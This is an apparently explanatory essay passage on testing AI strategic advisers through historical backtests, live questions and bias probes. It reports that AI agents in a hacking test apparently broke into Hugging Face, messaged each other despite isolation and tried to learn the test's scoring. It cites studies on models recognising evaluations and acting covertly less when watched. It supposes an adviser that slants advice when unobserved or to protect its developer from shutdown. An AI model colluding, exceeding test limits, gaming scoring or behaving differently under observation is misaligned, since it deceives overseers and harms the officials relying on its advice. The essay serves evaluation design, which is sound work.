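Payne's models used nuclear weapons in almost every game, while the model in the Arctic exercise never threatened to use them. The two exercises had different models, but they also had different rules. Escalation won territory in Payne's games but lost points in the Arctic exercise, so the results of a staged exercise can reflect its rules as much as the model's judgement.

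The Arctic exercise put an AI under pressure from real officials, which a backtest doesn't do. But experts judged the AI by whether its behaviour seemed plausible to them. In September 1962 American intelligence agencies thought putting medium-range missiles in Cuba would be inconsistent with Soviet practice. Experts who shared that view would have marked down an AI that correctly played the Soviet Union as sending them. A backtest can catch that mistake because it compares the forecast with what the Soviet government did.

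### An attack by AI agents

Recent AI incidents offer small cases closer to the crisis the president faces. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

A tester could set the as-of date at 16 July, provide only what Hugging Face had published, and ask the adviser for the probability that the attacker was a criminal group, a foreign government, an insider or a set of AI agents acting without orders. The adviser could then recommend what the government should do while the attacker was still unknown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, behaviour unlike that of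 any adversary in the Cuban missile crisis.

The case is a clean test only for models that finished training before the attack and can't search the web. Each new generation of models will have been trained on accounts of it. Testers should therefore collect and store existing models' answers as soon as possible after an incident. Even then, one company's security breach differs greatly from a confrontation between governments, and a handful of such incidents can't establish how well an adviser is calibrated.

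### An adviser that recognises a test

An adviser that scores highly on past crises may still behave well only when it recognises a test. Historical tests are especially easy to recognise, because nobody in 2026 needs advice on how to handle the Cuban missile crisis. Disguising the crisis may hide which one it is, but a dispute between invented countries such as Norland and Estmark still looks like an exercise.

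Models could often tell tests from real use more than a year ago. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated. Neither study tested strategic advice. In the Hugging Face case, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

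A small calculation shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose an adviser gives slanted advice on 10 percent of real requests, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 percent of tests, a tester will see slanted advice on

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent

of the questions, or about two out of 400. The tester would conclude that the problem is twenty times rarer than it is. If the adviser recognises every historical case, the tester will see nothing.

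Live questions help because a request to forecast next month's events looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a minister. A government could mix test questions into the adviser's ordinary work and compare the two sets of answers. It can't easily do this for the largest decisions, since a real request in a nuclear emergency would come with classified reports and extensive news coverage that no tester could fake.

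### An adviser with a stake in the answer

The adviser may also have a stake in a crisis that concerns AI. Carl Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI. The problem is much more serious if the official asks whether to shut down OpenAI's data centres. Even if the adviser has no goals of its own, its developer may have trained it, deliberately or not, to favour the company's products and views. An adviser that does have its own goals could be more dangerous if a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing them.

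Tests on past crises can't show whether an AI adviser would be honest about a crisis in which it has a stake. It has nothing to gain from the removal of Soviet missiles in 1962, so it could give excellent and honest advice on all 80 crises and still slant its advice about AI.

Testers can look for bias by changing who would benefit, much as CSIS varied the countries in its scenarios. They could write a case in which a government considers a six-month halt to training after an accident. One version would name the adviser's own developer, and another a competitor. If the adviser recommends a halt only for the competitor, with the same evidence against each, it is favouring its developer. A third version could replace the AI company with a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses, after experts had agreed that the risks were comparable, which might reveal whether the adviser is lenient towards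 AI in general.

An adviser that recognises the comparison could give matching answers and still slant its advice in a real crisis. Using advisers from several companies would help expose loyalty to one developer, but not a bias that all the advisers share. People without a financial interest in AI could also review the advice, but they may be unable to tell a slanted argument from a good one if the adviser understands the technology much better than they do.
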